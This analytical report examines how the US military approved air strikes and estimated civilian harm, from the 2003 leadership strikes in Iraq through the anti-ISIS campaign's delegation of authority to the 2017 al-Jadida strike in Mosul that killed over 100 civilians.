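In this case staff had made a damage estimate, which seems to have allowed for a high level of civilian harm. They could do little to reduce that harm by changing the bomb, since the 500-pound bomb was the smallest guided one available. A Central Command official told Human Rights Watch that the military needed smaller ones.

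On 7 April a B-1B bomber dropped four 2,000-pound bombs on a house in al-Mansur where intelligence suggested that Saddam was meeting one or both of his sons. The intelligence reportedly came from an intercepted satellite-phone call, supported by a human source. The bombs left a huge crater where three houses had stood. A Pentagon official admitted to Human Rights Watch that the damage estimate was inadequate because there had been too little time. US officials later conceded that they had thought the intelligence at the time was, in Jehl and Schmitt's words, "less than solid". US forces captured Saddam in December.

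The exemption from Rumsfeld's review may have mattered less in these four cases than it appears. None of the strikes killed more than 30 civilians, so accurate estimates would not have sent any of them to him under the ordinary rule, though a cautious estimate for four large bombs in al-Mansur might have. Even the President, who gave Dora Farms his personal attention, relied on the same mistaken report of a bunker as everyone else.

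### What a satellite phone can locate

US intelligence agencies tracked some Iraqi leaders through phones made for Thuraya, a satellite telephone company based in Abu Dhabi. Each phone contained a GPS chip, and the agencies used its coordinates to locate the caller. According to the manufacturer, the position was accurate only to within 100 metres.

Locating a phone to within 100 metres places the caller in a circle of about 31,400 square metres, which has room for 78 houses if each stands on a plot of 20 metres by 20. The bombs that fell on al-Mansur had a published accuracy of 13 metres, meaning that half of them should land within 13 metres of the aimpoint. The caller's circle was therefore about 60 times as large as the one around the aimpoint. A bomb could hit a chosen house precisely, but planners could not tell from the phone's location alone which house to choose.

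The coordinates also showed only where a phone was, not who was holding it. Iraqi leaders probably knew that the Americans tracked Thuraya calls and may have used the phones to mislead them. Early in April, Central Command told its own troops to stop using the phones because it feared the Iraqis could locate the troops in the same way.

Analysts tried to confirm the phone data with informers, which helped only if the informers were right. In al-Karrada, where the bombs killed six members of a household and orphaned a baby girl, a relative suspected that a family rival had lied to the Americans. He had no proof, and Human Rights Watch thought an intercepted call was a more likely explanation. Phone data cannot explain every failure, because the report from Dora Farms came from an agent who described the place.

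### Too slow or too hasty

Senior officers told Jehl and Schmitt that some strikes may have failed because the leaders kept moving. In those cases the intelligence was right when it arrived, and a faster response might have succeeded. Other officials said some of the intelligence had been wrong from the start, perhaps because Iraqis had planted it. One senior officer called it "all just guesswork". Striking faster would not have helped in those cases, although taking more time might have exposed the mistake. The record of 50 failures does not show how many strikes failed for each reason.

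The fifty failures should still have changed the commanders' expectations. If the strikes were independent and each had a one-in-ten chance of killing its target, the chance of fifty failures in a row would be about one in 200, so the real chance per strike was probably lower. This matters for proportionality, because a strike on Saddam has a much smaller anticipated advantage if he is almost certainly somewhere else. Human Rights Watch argued that continuing the strikes despite their record could amount to a failure to take all feasible precautions.

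Commanders could learn from failed strikes only if they knew the strikes had failed. A senior Central Command official told the organisation that the system for assessing strikes was "broken" and could not keep up with the fighting. After the al-Mansur strike, the Pentagon could report that the bombs had left a hole in the right place, but not who had been in the house. Rumsfeld's announcement about the Basra strike made a failure look like a success while the campaign was still going on.

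### How much the contrast proves

Human Rights Watch said the care taken over government buildings stood "in stark contrast" to the attacks on leaders. It attributed part of the difference to haste, which had prevented proper damage estimates. With a proper estimate, commanders would have known about the families next door, but still not that Saddam was absent.

The two groups of targets also differed in ways unrelated to approval. Ministries were fixed sites where few civilians lived, while leaders in hiding moved among ordinary houses.

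Other fast strikes suggest that speed alone did not cause the civilian deaths in the leadership strikes. Aircraft flew hundreds of missions against dynamic targets, but Human Rights Watch learned of only one mistaken air attack on a civilian vehicle. It found no civilian casualties from air strikes on Iraqi forces in the field, apart from strikes with cluster bombs. Many of those targets were military vehicles or weapons away from houses. The leadership strikes combined quick decisions, weak intelligence and residential locations, and the four case studies cannot show how much each factor contributed.

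The organisation sent three researchers to Iraq from 29 April to 1 June 2003. They visited ten cities, examined craters and weapon fragments, interviewed survivors and read thousands of hospital records. They interviewed only one member of the Iraqi armed forces and did not assess the military value of any target. They wanted to know how civilians had died and did not try to count the total, so the 42 deaths in the four case studies are a minimum for the 50 strikes. The researchers looked into other attacks that had killed civilians and seemed to be aimed at leaders, but could not confirm whom the military had meant to hit.

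Marc Garlasco, who co-wrote *Off Target*, had headed the Joint Staff's cell for targeting leaders during the war. He knew the process from the inside, but he was also judging work he had taken part in. Several senior military and intelligence officials separately confirmed the broad failure rate to Jehl and Schmitt.

### The military's defence

A senior Central Command official told Human Rights Watch that the Air Force had reviewed strikes for civilian harm "with excruciating pain". He said that staff still estimated civilian harm for targets that emerged during the war, and that software let them do it quickly. His account conflicts with what the two Pentagon sources said about the leadership strikes, unless he was describing the normal procedure and they were describing exceptions.

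Other officers defended the strikes. One said they had "demonstrated U.S. resolve and capabilities", a benefit that does not depend on hitting the intended person. Another told Jehl and Schmitt that "in a real fight, you go with what you've got". The second argument is more serious, because Saddam's death might have shortened the war and saved many lives, and waiting for certainty could have meant never striking. But it justifies acting on uncertain intelligence only if the commander has some idea of how likely the strike is to succeed and who lives nearby.

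The U.S. Department of Defense's review of Operation Iraqi Freedom, *OIF Strategic Lessons Learned*, lists time-sensitive targeting and its rules of engagement among the strengths that the military should preserve. Two-thirds of the time-sensitive missions concerned suspected weapons and terrorists, so the process may have looked better overall than it did against leaders.

### Deaths outside the air commanders' control

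Human Rights Watch concluded from hospital records that ground fighting, rather than air strikes, caused the vast majority of civilian deaths in the invasion. The Associated Press counted at least 3,420 civilian deaths from the records of 60 of Iraq's 124 hospitals. In Nasiriyya, where more than 400 civilians died, small-arms fire was the main cause.

The most harmful coalition practice was the use of cluster munitions in populated areas. Human Rights Watch's *Hundreds of Civilian Deaths in Iraq Were Preventable* (2003) reports that these weapons killed or wounded more than 1,000 civilians. American and British forces used almost 13,000 of the munitions, containing nearly two million smaller explosives.

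Ground forces fired the cluster munitions that did most of the damage. In the city of Hilla, American ground-launched cluster munitions caused 90 per cent of the civilian casualties. Human Rights Watch's *Conduct of the air war* (2003) records that the air forces dropped fewer cluster bombs near homes than in earlier wars, and that researchers found only isolated cases in cities. On 3 April McChrystal told reporters that US forces had used no cluster munitions in any urban area. As Moseley described it, the rule that sent high-casualty strikes to Rumsfeld for approval applied to planned air strikes, so a commander of rocket artillery outside Hilla could fire without his approval.

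## How strike approval moved down the ranks in the war against ISIS

In June 2014 ISIS seized Mosul, Iraq's second-largest city. US aircraft began bombing the group on 8 August, and a coalition of allies joined over the following months. President Barack Obama kept American troops out of ground combat, so Iraqi, Kurdish and Syrian forces had to retake the territory with coalition air support. Most of the strikes were dynamic.

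*The Air War Against the Islamic State* (Tarini, Haberman and Zeman, 2021), a study by the research organisation RAND for the US Air Force, gives the fullest account of who approved strikes. It draws on interviews with several of the generals who ran the campaign. The table combines its account with an April 2016 report by Military Times.

| Date | Who approved before | Who could approve after | Source |
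|---|---|---|---|
| August 2014 | General Lloyd Austin, head of US Central Command | Lieutenant General James Terry, who soon led the coalition's task force | Tarini and colleagues |
| Autumn 2014 | Terry | Brigadier generals in charge of strike cells, if they expected no civilian deaths | Tarini and colleagues |
| Late 2015 to April 2016 | The head of Central Command, for nearly all strikes that put civilians at risk | Lieutenant General Sean MacFarland, Terry's successor, and in some cases lower-ranking officers | Military Times |
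| December 2016 | Brigadier generals, or a lieutenant general for some strikes | Also commanders of advisory teams able to direct aircraft themselves, under certain conditions | Tarini and colleagues |

### The strike cells

A strike cell is an operations room where staff, a legal adviser and an approving officer handle strike requests. The two main cells in Iraq had about 50 people each and belonged to joint operations centres in Baghdad and in Erbil, the capital of the Kurdish region. Special operations forces ran other cells in Iraq and all the cells for Syria, which were smaller and could work around the clock with 20 staff.

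A request began when local troops, an aircrew or the cell's staff spotted a possible target. The staff checked that it was a legitimate target under the rules of engagement and chose a weapon. The brigadier general then decided whether to approve the strike. In Iraq, an Iraqi or Kurdish official also had to agree.

The cells included controllers, specialists who direct aircraft onto a target and clear them to release weapons. In Afghanistan, controllers had usually been at the front with local troops. In Iraq, they had to stay in command posts until late December 2016, so live video from drones was their only view of the front. They also used the video to check local troops' reports, which were often imprecise.

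Central Command set the casualty cut-off value at zero, so a brigadier general had to send any strike that might kill a civilian up the chain of command for approval. Many officers thought the White House had imposed this limit, but senior Obama officials denied it.

Pilots complained that approval for dynamic strikes routinely took more than 30 minutes, and sometimes hours. But in the battle for Kobani, a Syrian town on the Turkish border, the air commander said the average approval time was "measured in minutes, not hours, or even halves of hours". Kobani had a clear front line, and the coalition did not need the Syrian government's consent. Much of the delay in Iraq may have come from uncertainty about the target and the need for Iraqi agreement, rather than from the approving officer's rank.

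In the first ten months of the war, 74 per cent of the aircraft sent to attack ground targets returned without dropping a bomb. Critics blamed the restrictions, and France, Britain and Iraqi commanders were also unhappy with the American rules, according to a Washington Post report cited by Just Security, a legal analysis site. In the next ten months the share fell to 43 per cent. Tarini and colleagues credit better intelligence and looser rules. But Iraqi forces also went on the offensive in that period, which forced ISIS fighters into the open, so it is unclear from these figures how much difference faster approval made.

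### Delegation from late 2015

Lieutenant General Charles Brown, who became air commander in June 2015, wanted colonels to be able to approve strikes, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Gradualism to a Fault* (2021). But Tarini and colleagues found that, before April 2016, the authority never went below the brigadier generals in the strike cells.

Approval did move down the ranks for strikes that might kill civilians. Commanders in Iraq had needed formal approval from Central Command's headquarters in Tampa, Florida, for nearly all such strikes. In April 2016 Colonel Steve Warren, the coalition's spokesman, said that the authority had been moving down gradually for six months. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Changing the Rules of Engagement* reported that MacFarland or his deputy could now make the decision. Warren told reporters that the level of approval depended on how many civilians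 were at risk, and that the most dangerous strikes might still have to go to Tampa.

The day before, Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016) had cited six unnamed Defense Department officials, who said that commanders had previously accepted civilian casualties only in very limited cases. Now, in several areas, a strike could go ahead with up to ten expected civilian casualties, depending on the value of the target. An area might be as small as a city block, and the permission might last only a few hours. The riskiest strikes needed White House approval. The officials did not say which officer could approve which number.

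Ten was therefore a limit for particular places and times. Tarini and colleagues write that commanders raised the cut-off slightly but that zero remained the goal. Defense Daily reports that zero stopped being the usual cut-off in late 2016, which is compatible with the April reports if higher cut-offs were exceptions until then. Ten was not unusual compared with earlier limits in Iraq and Afghanistan. A retired officer told Military Times that the cut-off had reached 26 for some targets in Iraq from 2007 and had been nine in Afghanistan in 2010.

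### Why headquarters let go

Commanders wanted the change mainly because some targets, such as a senior militant driving along an open road, could be gone before Tampa replied.

Another reason, Warren said, was that headquarters kept seeing the same kinds of request. Over time, he said, it would tell commanders, "You don't need to show us that anymore." His example was oil trucks, which the coalition had begun attacking in large numbers in late 2015 to cut off ISIS's income.

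Peter Gersten, then the coalition's deputy commander for operations and intelligence, told Defense Daily that if he expected a strike to exceed the cut-off, he asked MacFarland. MacFarland eventually told him to call Central Command directly. Gersten said he had woken Austin in the night to ask for a value of 15, and that Austin told him "100 times out of 100" to do what he thought best. Gersten took this to mean that Austin trusted him to judge proportionality himself.

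If Austin always answered this way, the calls took time and added little scrutiny. But as with the high-casualty strikes that Rumsfeld approved in 2003, having to ask may have kept officers from proposing strikes with weaker justifications. An officer has to believe in a strike to wake a four-star general for it, and he may not apply the same standard once he can approve it himself.

Another weakness of delegating by type of target is that the danger to civilians varies within a type. Two oil trucks have the same military value, but one may stand alone in the desert while the other is in a queue with a dozen drivers asleep in their cabs. The coalition had earlier spared the trucks because it classed the drivers as civilians, and it dropped leaflets telling them to flee before it attacked. A long run of approvals shows that headquarters accepted the reasons for hitting oil trucks, but it is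 a much poorer guide to who will be near the next one.

### The December 2016 directive

Iraqi forces began their assault on Mosul in October 2016. In the early fighting, ISIS sent 10 to 15 vehicle bombs a day against them, and about 80 per cent of these killed soldiers or damaged units. By December, their advance into eastern Mosul was stalling, and the Counter Terrorism Service, Iraq's elite force, was taking heavy losses.

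On 26 December Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, who had succeeded MacFarland in August, issued Tactical Directive 1. Tarini and colleagues explain that strikes had until then needed approval from a brigadier general or, in some cases, a lieutenant general. The directive let the commander of an American advisory team approve some strikes if the team had its own controllers. For defensive strikes, that commander could be a lieutenant colonel. The coalition's spokesman, Colonel John Dorrian, described this as the "ability to call in airstrikes without going through a strike cell".

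The same directive sent more coalition troops forward to work beside Iraqi units. Most advisers had been at the headquarters of Iraqi divisions, each made up of several brigades, so they heard about a brigade's troubles only after its officers had reported them. Washington had allowed advisers to accompany brigades and battalions since April, but Townsend told TIME that the main shift to brigades, the level he called "the sweet spot", came in late November and early December. Advisers joined the smaller battalions only when a mission called for it.

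Military Times' *U.S. changes rules of engagement for Mosul fight in Iraq* (2017), an Associated Press report, describes how this worked two months later. When the Iraqi 9th Division came under mortar fire south of Mosul, Brigadier General Walid Khalifa telephoned his American adviser, Lieutenant Colonel James Browning, with the mortar's rough position. Browning then phoned colleagues at a nearby coalition base and asked them to find the mortar with aerial surveillance and destroy it. A few months earlier, his request would probably have gone through a command centre much farther away.

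The new arrangement removed a step from the chain, but the coalition still had to find the mortar, because Khalifa knew only roughly where it was. The arrangement also changed the adviser's point of view. Browning said of threats to his Iraqi counterpart that "we take it just as seriously as if we are under threat". That attitude helps soldiers under fire, but it may also make it harder for an adviser to give full weight to the danger to a family in the building the fire is coming from.

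Commanders believed that speed saved lives. Martin, the major general who led the coalition's land forces, called the improvement in responsiveness "tremendous" and thought it helped Iraqi units attack at a faster pace. Townsend argued that when the front stopped moving, the two sides fired explosives at each other across the same street for days, harming both soldiers and civilians. A controller in Syria told Tarini and colleagues that local forces could not have taken the cities of Tabqah and Raqqa without delegated strike authority.

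Most air strikes still went through the strike cells. The cells controlled the airspace and, Tarini and colleagues found, could usually approve a strike faster than an adviser could. Advisers at Mosul used their new power mostly to fire artillery at ISIS mortars and other weapons, and only sometimes to approve air strikes.

Three weeks after the directive, one planned target still went through both a general's board and a strike cell. According to a military file released to Airwars (2022), a group that monitors civilian deaths, the land command's targeting staff had studied two buildings that they believed ISIS was using as a headquarters. They presented the target at the commanding general's board on 14 January 2017. The general approved their recommendations, and staff sent the file to the Baghdad strike cell, which was to carry out the attack as a dynamic strike.

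### Were the rules loosened?

The directive drew little attention until the coalition bombed a house in Mosul's al-Jadida district on 17 March 2017 and more than 100 civilians died. Reporters then asked whether the military had relaxed its rules of engagement, and officials gave answers that were hard to reconcile.

- **Dorrian** had already confirmed to the Associated Press in February that the December directive adjusted the rules of engagement.
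- **Captain Jeff Davis**, a Pentagon spokesman, told the New York Times on 24 March that there had been "no loosening of the rules of engagement".
- **Townsend** acknowledged "relatively minor adjustments" a few days later, but said they had not caused the rise in reported civilian deaths. The Washington Times (2017) reported that senior officials at Central Command had approved the changes.
- **General Joseph Votel**, Austin's successor, told Congress on 29 March that "we have not relaxed the rules of engagement". According to The Washington Times, he also said that commanders could now delegate control of air power "down to the tactical edge".

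Some of the disagreement was about what "rules of engagement" means. Business Insider's *The Pentagon says its rules of engagement haven't changed* quotes a journalist who learned from Browning's press officer that the "procedures" had changed but the rules had not. The term can mean only the conditions for using force, such as positive identification of the target, in which case Davis and Votel may have been right. If it also covers who must approve a strike, Dorrian was right, because the directive changed that. Outsiders could not compare the old and new texts, because the military keeps such rules classified.

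Human Rights Watch's *Iraq Airstrike Vetting Changes Raise Concerns* (2017) argues that it does not matter what the vetting changes are called. The Baghdad strike cell had supplied information about the target area, confirmed that the enemy was there and recommended how to attack. Human Rights Watch reasoned that if a strike bypassed the cell, the coalition would have less time and information to work out how many civilians were present, and fewer checks on the target itself. It also doubted whether the coalition could properly verify what its local partners reported. But it acknowledged other possible causes of the rising deaths, including the pace of the battle and the density of the city.

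Townsend's public affairs director, Colonel Joseph Scrocca, responded to such criticism by saying that the standards were the same. He said each strike still needed approval from both a coalition officer and an Iraqi officer, and the directive only let Townsend delegate certain approvals. The Cipher Brief, which reported his remarks, published a legal analysis that supports him on the grounds that junior commanders must obey the same law of war as senior ones and that Townsend could withdraw the power from anyone who misused it.

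This is a good argument that the delegation was lawful. But the analysis also cites the Pentagon's own manual, which explains that risky strikes are referred upwards because senior commanders understand the wider campaign better and can provide more resources for precautions. An adviser with a brigade might have no spare drone to watch a house for another hour, while a general could move one from elsewhere. The analysis concludes that the coalition made a rational choice to give up some of this advantage for speed.

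The critics' case is weaker for the al-Jadida strike, which prompted the dispute. A brigadier general at Erbil approved it, according to Defense Daily, so it had the senior approval that the older rules would normally have required.

The word "loosened" fits the earlier change better, because that change affected how much harm commanders would tolerate as well as who decided. In 2016 the six officials described places where commanders would accept up to ten expected casualties, after previously accepting almost none. Warren denied at the time that the change would lead to more civilian casualties.

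### What changed under Obama and under Trump

The delegation to the strike cells, the higher cut-off values and Tactical Directive 1 all date from Obama's presidency. Townsend issued the directive 25 days before Donald Trump took office. Many people connected the new procedures with Trump because the al-Jadida strike took place two months after he became president.

Browning told the Associated Press on 23 February 2017 that his powers came from the December directive and from another issued "a few weeks ago", probably in Trump's first weeks in office. He did not say what each directive had added.

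In April 2017 Trump said he had given the military "total authorization". He let the Pentagon make important decisions on the use of force without asking him. This changed authority at the top of the chain of command, while the directives had moved it between ranks in the field. Townsend told TIME that no increase in authority had significantly changed how the coalition worked, but that it had "freed us up a bit" to fight more aggressively. That could affect how willing officers were to approve a strike, even if the same people could approve it.

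In January 2017, the Trump administration also reportedly loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Yemen. Those strikes were part of a separate campaign against al-Qaeda, and the change did not alter the approval chain in Iraq or Syria.

### The end of the cut-off value

In 2018, under Trump, the Pentagon removed casualty cut-off values from its procedure for estimating collateral damage. A spokesman, Mike Howard, told Defense Daily that "we did not find them to be either effective or useful". The Pentagon described the removal as one of the lessons of the war against ISIS, but published no comparison of strikes with and without a cut-off.

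Gersten's account of where the numbers came from helps explain why some officers disliked them. On the first night of the war in Afghanistan in 2001, he said, a drone found the Taliban leader, Mullah Omar, getting into a car. A Central Command lawyer stopped the strike because nobody could prove that the four people around him were bodyguards, and Omar escaped. Central Command then held a conference to agree on numbers in advance. If the limit was six and there were four people near the target, the commander could go ahead without an argument.

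The number was therefore meant to free commanders to act, but once it was zero it restricted them. Gersten also thought that no fixed number could allow for the confusion of combat, when an officer may have only seconds to decide. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, argued that zero went far beyond what the law requires and gave ISIS more time to commit atrocities.

Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, who had advised the chairman of the Joint Chiefs on human rights from 2016 to 2018, objected that without a cut-off value or something like it, "you don't have the forcing mechanism to have that conversation" about how many civilian deaths are acceptable in a particular war. Leaders who set a number have to discuss this before the bombing starts, and an officer who wants to exceed it has to discuss it again. Commanders without a cut-off must still estimate the harm and judge whether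 it is excessive, but they can do so without telling anyone above them.

Chris Woods, the director of Airwars, also regretted the change. He said there was strong evidence that civilians fared better when the value was low, and that commanders far from the people they bombed needed such a check. He would have worried less if the military had been good at learning from its mistakes.

Marc Garlasco, who had worked on targeting for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, was more willing to drop the number. He doubted it was useful because the Pentagon did not compare its estimates with the actual deaths. He preferred a broader approach in which the military tracks civilian harm, investigates it and uses the results in training.

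## The al-Jadida strike in Mosul, 17 March 2017

At 8:24 a.m. on 17 March 2017, a coalition aircraft dropped a 500-pound guided bomb on a two-storey house in al-Jadida, a district of western Mosul. The target was two ISIS snipers on the upper floor. The house collapsed, killing more than 100 civilians who were sheltering inside.

Brigadier General Matthew Isler of the US Air Force led the American investigation. In *Executive Summary of the Investigation of the Alleged Civilian Casualty Incident*, Isler (2017) found that the strike complied with the rules of engagement and the law, and that the house collapsed because of explosives ISIS had hidden in it. He could draw on weapons experts, visits to the site and interviews with survivors. But he was a deputy commander in the coalition's land command and reported to its head, so he was not independent of the forces he was investigating.

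### From sniper fire to the bomb

Iraq's Counter Terrorism Service had held the same front line for three days. At about 7 a.m. on 17 March, it began a planned advance into a new part of the district, which 35 to 40 ISIS fighters controlled. During the assault, its observers saw two snipers firing from the south-west corner of the house's upper floor and asked for a strike.

The Iraqi battalion and brigade commanders approved the request. An Iraqi forward air controller then planned the strike with coalition advisers, and the request went to the strike cell in Erbil. The Iraqis asked for air support at about 8 a.m., according to *Pentagon*, a report for the military newspaper Stars and Stripes (Copp, 2017). That left roughly 24 minutes for the checks, the approval and the attack. Isler does not say how long the approving officer took.

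The Erbil staff reviewed intelligence on ISIS activity around the house, the position of friendly troops and past reports of where civilians lived. Weapons specialists compared bombs and fuses. The target engagement authority, a brigadier general, positively identified the snipers and decided that the rules of engagement allowed the attack. He chose a GBU-38, a satellite-guided bomb containing 192 pounds of explosive, with a delayed fuse. Afterwards the Iraqi observers reported that the bomb had destroyed the snipers' position.

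This was the sixth of 81 times that coalition forces used weapons in support of the Iraqi unit that day. Twelve of the day's strikes were in al-Jadida, according to Military Times (2017).

The general's picture of the house differed from what Isler later found:

| Part of the house | What the approving general believed | What Isler found |
|---|---|---|
| Upper floor | Two snipers | Two snipers and a large store of explosives |
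| Lower floors | No known civilians | Between 101 and 137 civilians |
| Expected and actual damage | Damage to the upper floor only | Collapse of the whole house |

### Why nobody saw the families

ISIS fighters had been driving families out of their homes in the district. One man told Human Rights Watch that the fighters had ordered at least 45 families out of a four-block area on 9 March. He and his brother took their families to the large house of a friend, a businessman named Tayseer Abu Tawfiq, who turned nobody away. About 140 people had gathered there by 15 March. Survivors told investigators that people went there because it was the strongest building in the neighbourhood.

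Bad weather kept drones from watching the area on 15 and 16 March. In *Pentagon Reveals Results Of Probe Into Deadly Mosul Airstrike*, Welna (2017) reported for the American broadcaster NPR that the weather was still bad on the morning of the strike, so the coalition had no live video and relied on the Iraqi observers. The observers could see the back of the house, where the snipers were, but not parts of the front, which Isler called "blind zones". ISIS had also knocked holes in the walls between houses, so its fighters could move explosives and weapons without crossing the street.

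The weather explains only part of the failure. If the man's dates are right, most of the families had arrived before the weather blocked the drones' view of the district. The coalition had watched ISIS evict people, so it knew that families had been displaced, but not where they had gone.

It also had reason to expect many civilians. Between 750,000 and 800,000 people lived in western Mosul when the assault there began, and the Iraqi government had at first told them to stay and shelter, according to *Protection of Civilians in Mosul* (2017), a report by the humanitarian organisations CIVIC and InterAction. Aircraft had dropped leaflets with the same advice.

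Isler writes that the Iraqi observers had identified no civilians in the sector before the strike. Residents disputed this in The New York Times' *At Site of Deaths, Our Reporters Find Cost of U.S.-ISIS Battle*. One had heard the soldiers' voices, and another said an Iraqi sniper had waved to him from a nearby building. These accounts suggest that some soldiers knew people were still living in the neighbourhood, but they do not prove that anyone knew about the crowd in Abu Tawfiq's house.

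There had been a warning three days earlier, when a coalition strike down the street killed 27 civilians in a building next to the target. In September 2017 the coalition accepted responsibility for those deaths, according to Airwars. Isler does not mention the incident in his summary, and the Erbil staff may not have known about the deaths by 17 March.

### The number of dead

Isler counted 105 civilian deaths, 101 in the house and four next door. Another 36 people may have been there, but he could not establish what happened to them. The man who spoke to Human Rights Watch had helped to recover at least 100 bodies from the house and said relatives were looking for another 37 people. The Intercept (2020) reported that an Iraqi colonel gave a total of 141 bodies, which is the sum of Isler's 105 deaths and the 36 people he could not account for.

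The best-supported range for this one strike is 105 to 141 deaths. Higher figures generally cover a wider area. The Associated Press reported that rescue teams recovered more than 200 bodies from the neighbourhood, but fighting had destroyed other houses there around the same time. An Iraqi civil defence official gave a figure of 278 for several homes. Airwars lists local claims as high as 520 but thinks they may combine deaths from several days of violence.

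### What brought the house down

Isler's main physical evidence is the location of the damage. The bomb came through the northern part of the roof, at the front, but the crater and the worst structural damage were at the back. His experts concluded that this damage required more than four times the bomb's explosive charge, or over 768 pounds. His team calculated that the bomb alone should have damaged no more than 16 to 20 per cent of the building. Isler told reporters that ISIS had placed about 1,000 pounds of explosives in the house.

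Investigators also found traces of nitroglycerin and of PETN, an explosive used in detonating cord, neither of which was consistent with the bomb's filling. Witnesses had reported a second, larger explosion immediately after the first, according to BuzzFeed News' *The US Military Admits That It Was Behind The Deaths*. An Iraqi Counter Terrorism Service commander who inspected the site told Human Rights Watch that he had seen signs of TNT and that the damage looked like the result of an internal explosion.

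Iraq's military command went further and denied that an air strike had hit the house. It claimed that ISIS had rigged all the walls with bombs, according to Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet. But Major General Maan al-Saadi of the Iraqi special forces told The New York Times that his men had called in the strike that killed the civilians.

Residents rejected the account of hidden explosives. Associated Press' *Witnesses* (2017) draws on interviews with seven people, including Ali Zanoun, one of only two survivors from the house. Zanoun said no armed men had been there. A man called Khaled, who had left the afternoon before the strike because of the crowding, asked whether he would have stayed in a house full of explosives. The next-door neighbour visited that evening and saw no militants.

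Zanoun's description of the house is especially hard to reconcile with Isler's findings. He said women sheltered in the basement and men on the two floors above, which would put some of the men on the same floor as the explosives. ISIS could hardly have carried hundreds of pounds of explosives into the house unnoticed. Isler admitted that nobody had seen ISIS move the explosives and that he did not know when it did, but he thought it had had several opportunities.

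The residents gave strong evidence about what people saw in the house, but they had no competing analysis of the blast. They can explain the chemical traces more easily than the position of the crater, because ISIS was using car bombs in the district and the traces could have come from other explosions. Isler published a summary without the measurements behind his conclusions. He also did not explain why a bomb aimed at the south-west corner entered at the north, though in a house this small the two points may have been only a few metres apart. On balance, a large second explosion seems likely.

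Isler also claimed that ISIS set a trap to make the coalition kill civilians, but the support for this is weaker. He relied partly on a neighbour who said ISIS fighters had told him to leave the day before. ISIS often forced people out of areas it was about to lose, so the warning does not show that it planned to provoke a strike. Fighters could also have stored explosives there to use against the advancing troops.

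Both sides also cited the house's poor position for snipers as evidence. Isler thought real snipers would have chosen a taller building with a better view, so these two must have been bait. The witnesses argued that the poor position made it unlikely snipers had been there. One survivor told Human Rights Watch that he saw a single fighter pass through just before the explosion, and another resident had heard second-hand that one man fired a few shots from the roof and ran.

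### Would a more senior officer have refused?

Lieutenant General Townsend said his recent changes to the approval rules had played no part in the strike, according to the Anchorage Daily News. He was right about the level of approval, since a brigadier general would normally have made the decision under the older rules too.

A general in Baghdad or Tampa would have received the same report of two snipers firing on allied troops, no civilians in sight and a bomb expected to damage only one floor. He would probably have approved the strike too. Isler doesn't give the staff's pre-strike estimate of civilian casualties, but it was presumably zero if they thought the house held no civilians. Even under the strict casualty cut-off that applied earlier in the war, the decision would then have stayed in Erbil.

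Staff could instead have assumed that the house held an ordinary number of people. It measured about 2,200 square feet, so at four people per thousand square feet, the night-time density in the earlier invented example, they would have expected about nine. Under a cut-off of zero, that estimate could have sent the request to a higher commander, but it would still have left out more than nine-tenths of the people inside.

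A more senior officer might have asked where the evicted families had gone, or when the front of the house was last visible on camera, but the general in Erbil could have asked the same questions. A more senior officer might also have found it easier to wait, being further from the Iraqi troops' losses, though the general was already about 50 miles away. Neither officer could have obtained drone footage through the cloud.

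Senior commanders had a better chance of preventing the deaths through a general rule. After the strike, they began to assume that every house in the part of Mosul that ISIS still held contained civilians. Associated Press reported that Iraqi special forces were also told to request strikes on gardens and roads beside ISIS positions instead of on buildings. Either rule could have changed the decision on 17 March, and commanders already knew enough about the crowded city to justify one. The change may not have lasted, since Iraqi officers told the news agency that after a pause they returned to fighting as before.

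### Would more time have helped?

Three days of watching from the same positions had revealed nothing, so another half-hour probably wouldn't have either. Staff needed a different view of the house, such as drone video or a report from someone who had seen the front.

Twelve days later, ISIS fighters fired on Iraqi forces from another compound in western Mosul. The coalition did not strike it because live video showed civilians inside, according to CENTCOM's *March 29th, West Mosul, Iraq* (2017), a condensed surveillance recording. The approval rules were broadly the same, but this time staff could see the civilians. The comparison is limited because the Pentagon chose which video to release, and by then staff were looking for civilians in exactly this situation.

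A delay of several hours might have saved people by luck. The neighbour told Human Rights Watch that the families were preparing to leave that morning. But a delay would also have kept Iraqi troops under fire or forced them to stop advancing. Isler judged that their losses would have been unacceptable, although he did not say how many men the snipers had hit. About 500 members of the Iraqi forces had already been killed in eastern Mosul, so their commanders had good reason to want quick support.

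The coalition may also have had more time than the 24 minutes suggest. Iraqi troops had been taking sniper fire from the house for days and had watched it for two days before requesting the strike, according to WEIS Radio's *US airstrike in Mosul caused explosion that killed more than 100*, an ABC News report. Isler's summary mentions the snipers only during the assault. If the ABC report is right, staff could have started studying the house well before the request reached Erbil.

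Speed mattered most in deciding when to advance on the ground. The front had not moved for three days, but commanders went ahead after two days without drone coverage and before the weather had cleared. Waiting would have given ISIS more time to prepare its defences, but it might have let the coalition look at the houses again before bombing them.

Pressure for speed may also have made staff more willing to proceed without video. General Ali Jamil, an Iraqi special forces intelligence officer, told The New York Times that he had never seen such quick support. He complained that earlier requests had been delayed "on the excuse of checking the location or looking for civilians". He was describing the campaign in general, but staff needed to make those checks on the house in al-Jadida.

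### The missing information

Under either account of the collapse, the general approved the strike without knowing that more than 100 people were in the house. His lack of that information contributed more to the deaths than his rank or the speed of his decision. If Isler is right about the explosives, the general did not know about them either. If the residents are right, his staff badly underestimated the damage the bomb would do to the building, and a smaller weapon might have saved many lives. Amnesty International cited the strike as an example of needless deaths from an overly powerful weapon or inadequate precautions.

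Isler concluded that the general "could not have predicted" the combined effect of the bomb and the explosives. That may be true of this store of explosives, but the coalition had watched ISIS plant explosives in the district. The standard damage estimate left out secondary explosions, so the staff could follow the procedure correctly without giving the general any estimate of the secondary explosion that, by Isler's account, killed most of the people in the house.

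## Strikes approved as self-defence

At al-Jadida, a brigadier general approved the strike on two snipers after his staff compared bombs and reviewed reports of where civilians lived. US forces could also treat a strike as self-defence, which let them skip much of this work. In Syria, a secretive special operations unit came to classify most of its strikes as self-defence.

### What the rules waive

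A building such as a clinic must usually be removed from the no-strike list before forces can attack it. In their 2009 instruction, the Joint Chiefs of Staff waive that step when troops are taking fire from the building, unless the Defense Secretary has expressly limited that authority. The exception exists because a patrol could be killed before anyone updated the list.

As written, the waiver covers only the change to the lists. It does not mention the separate rule that the enemy must be warned before a misused hospital loses its protection. The damage estimate does not limit self-defence either, but troops should use only the force they need to respond decisively, and only for as long as they need it. That limit depends on the threat, and the rule of proportionality still applies.

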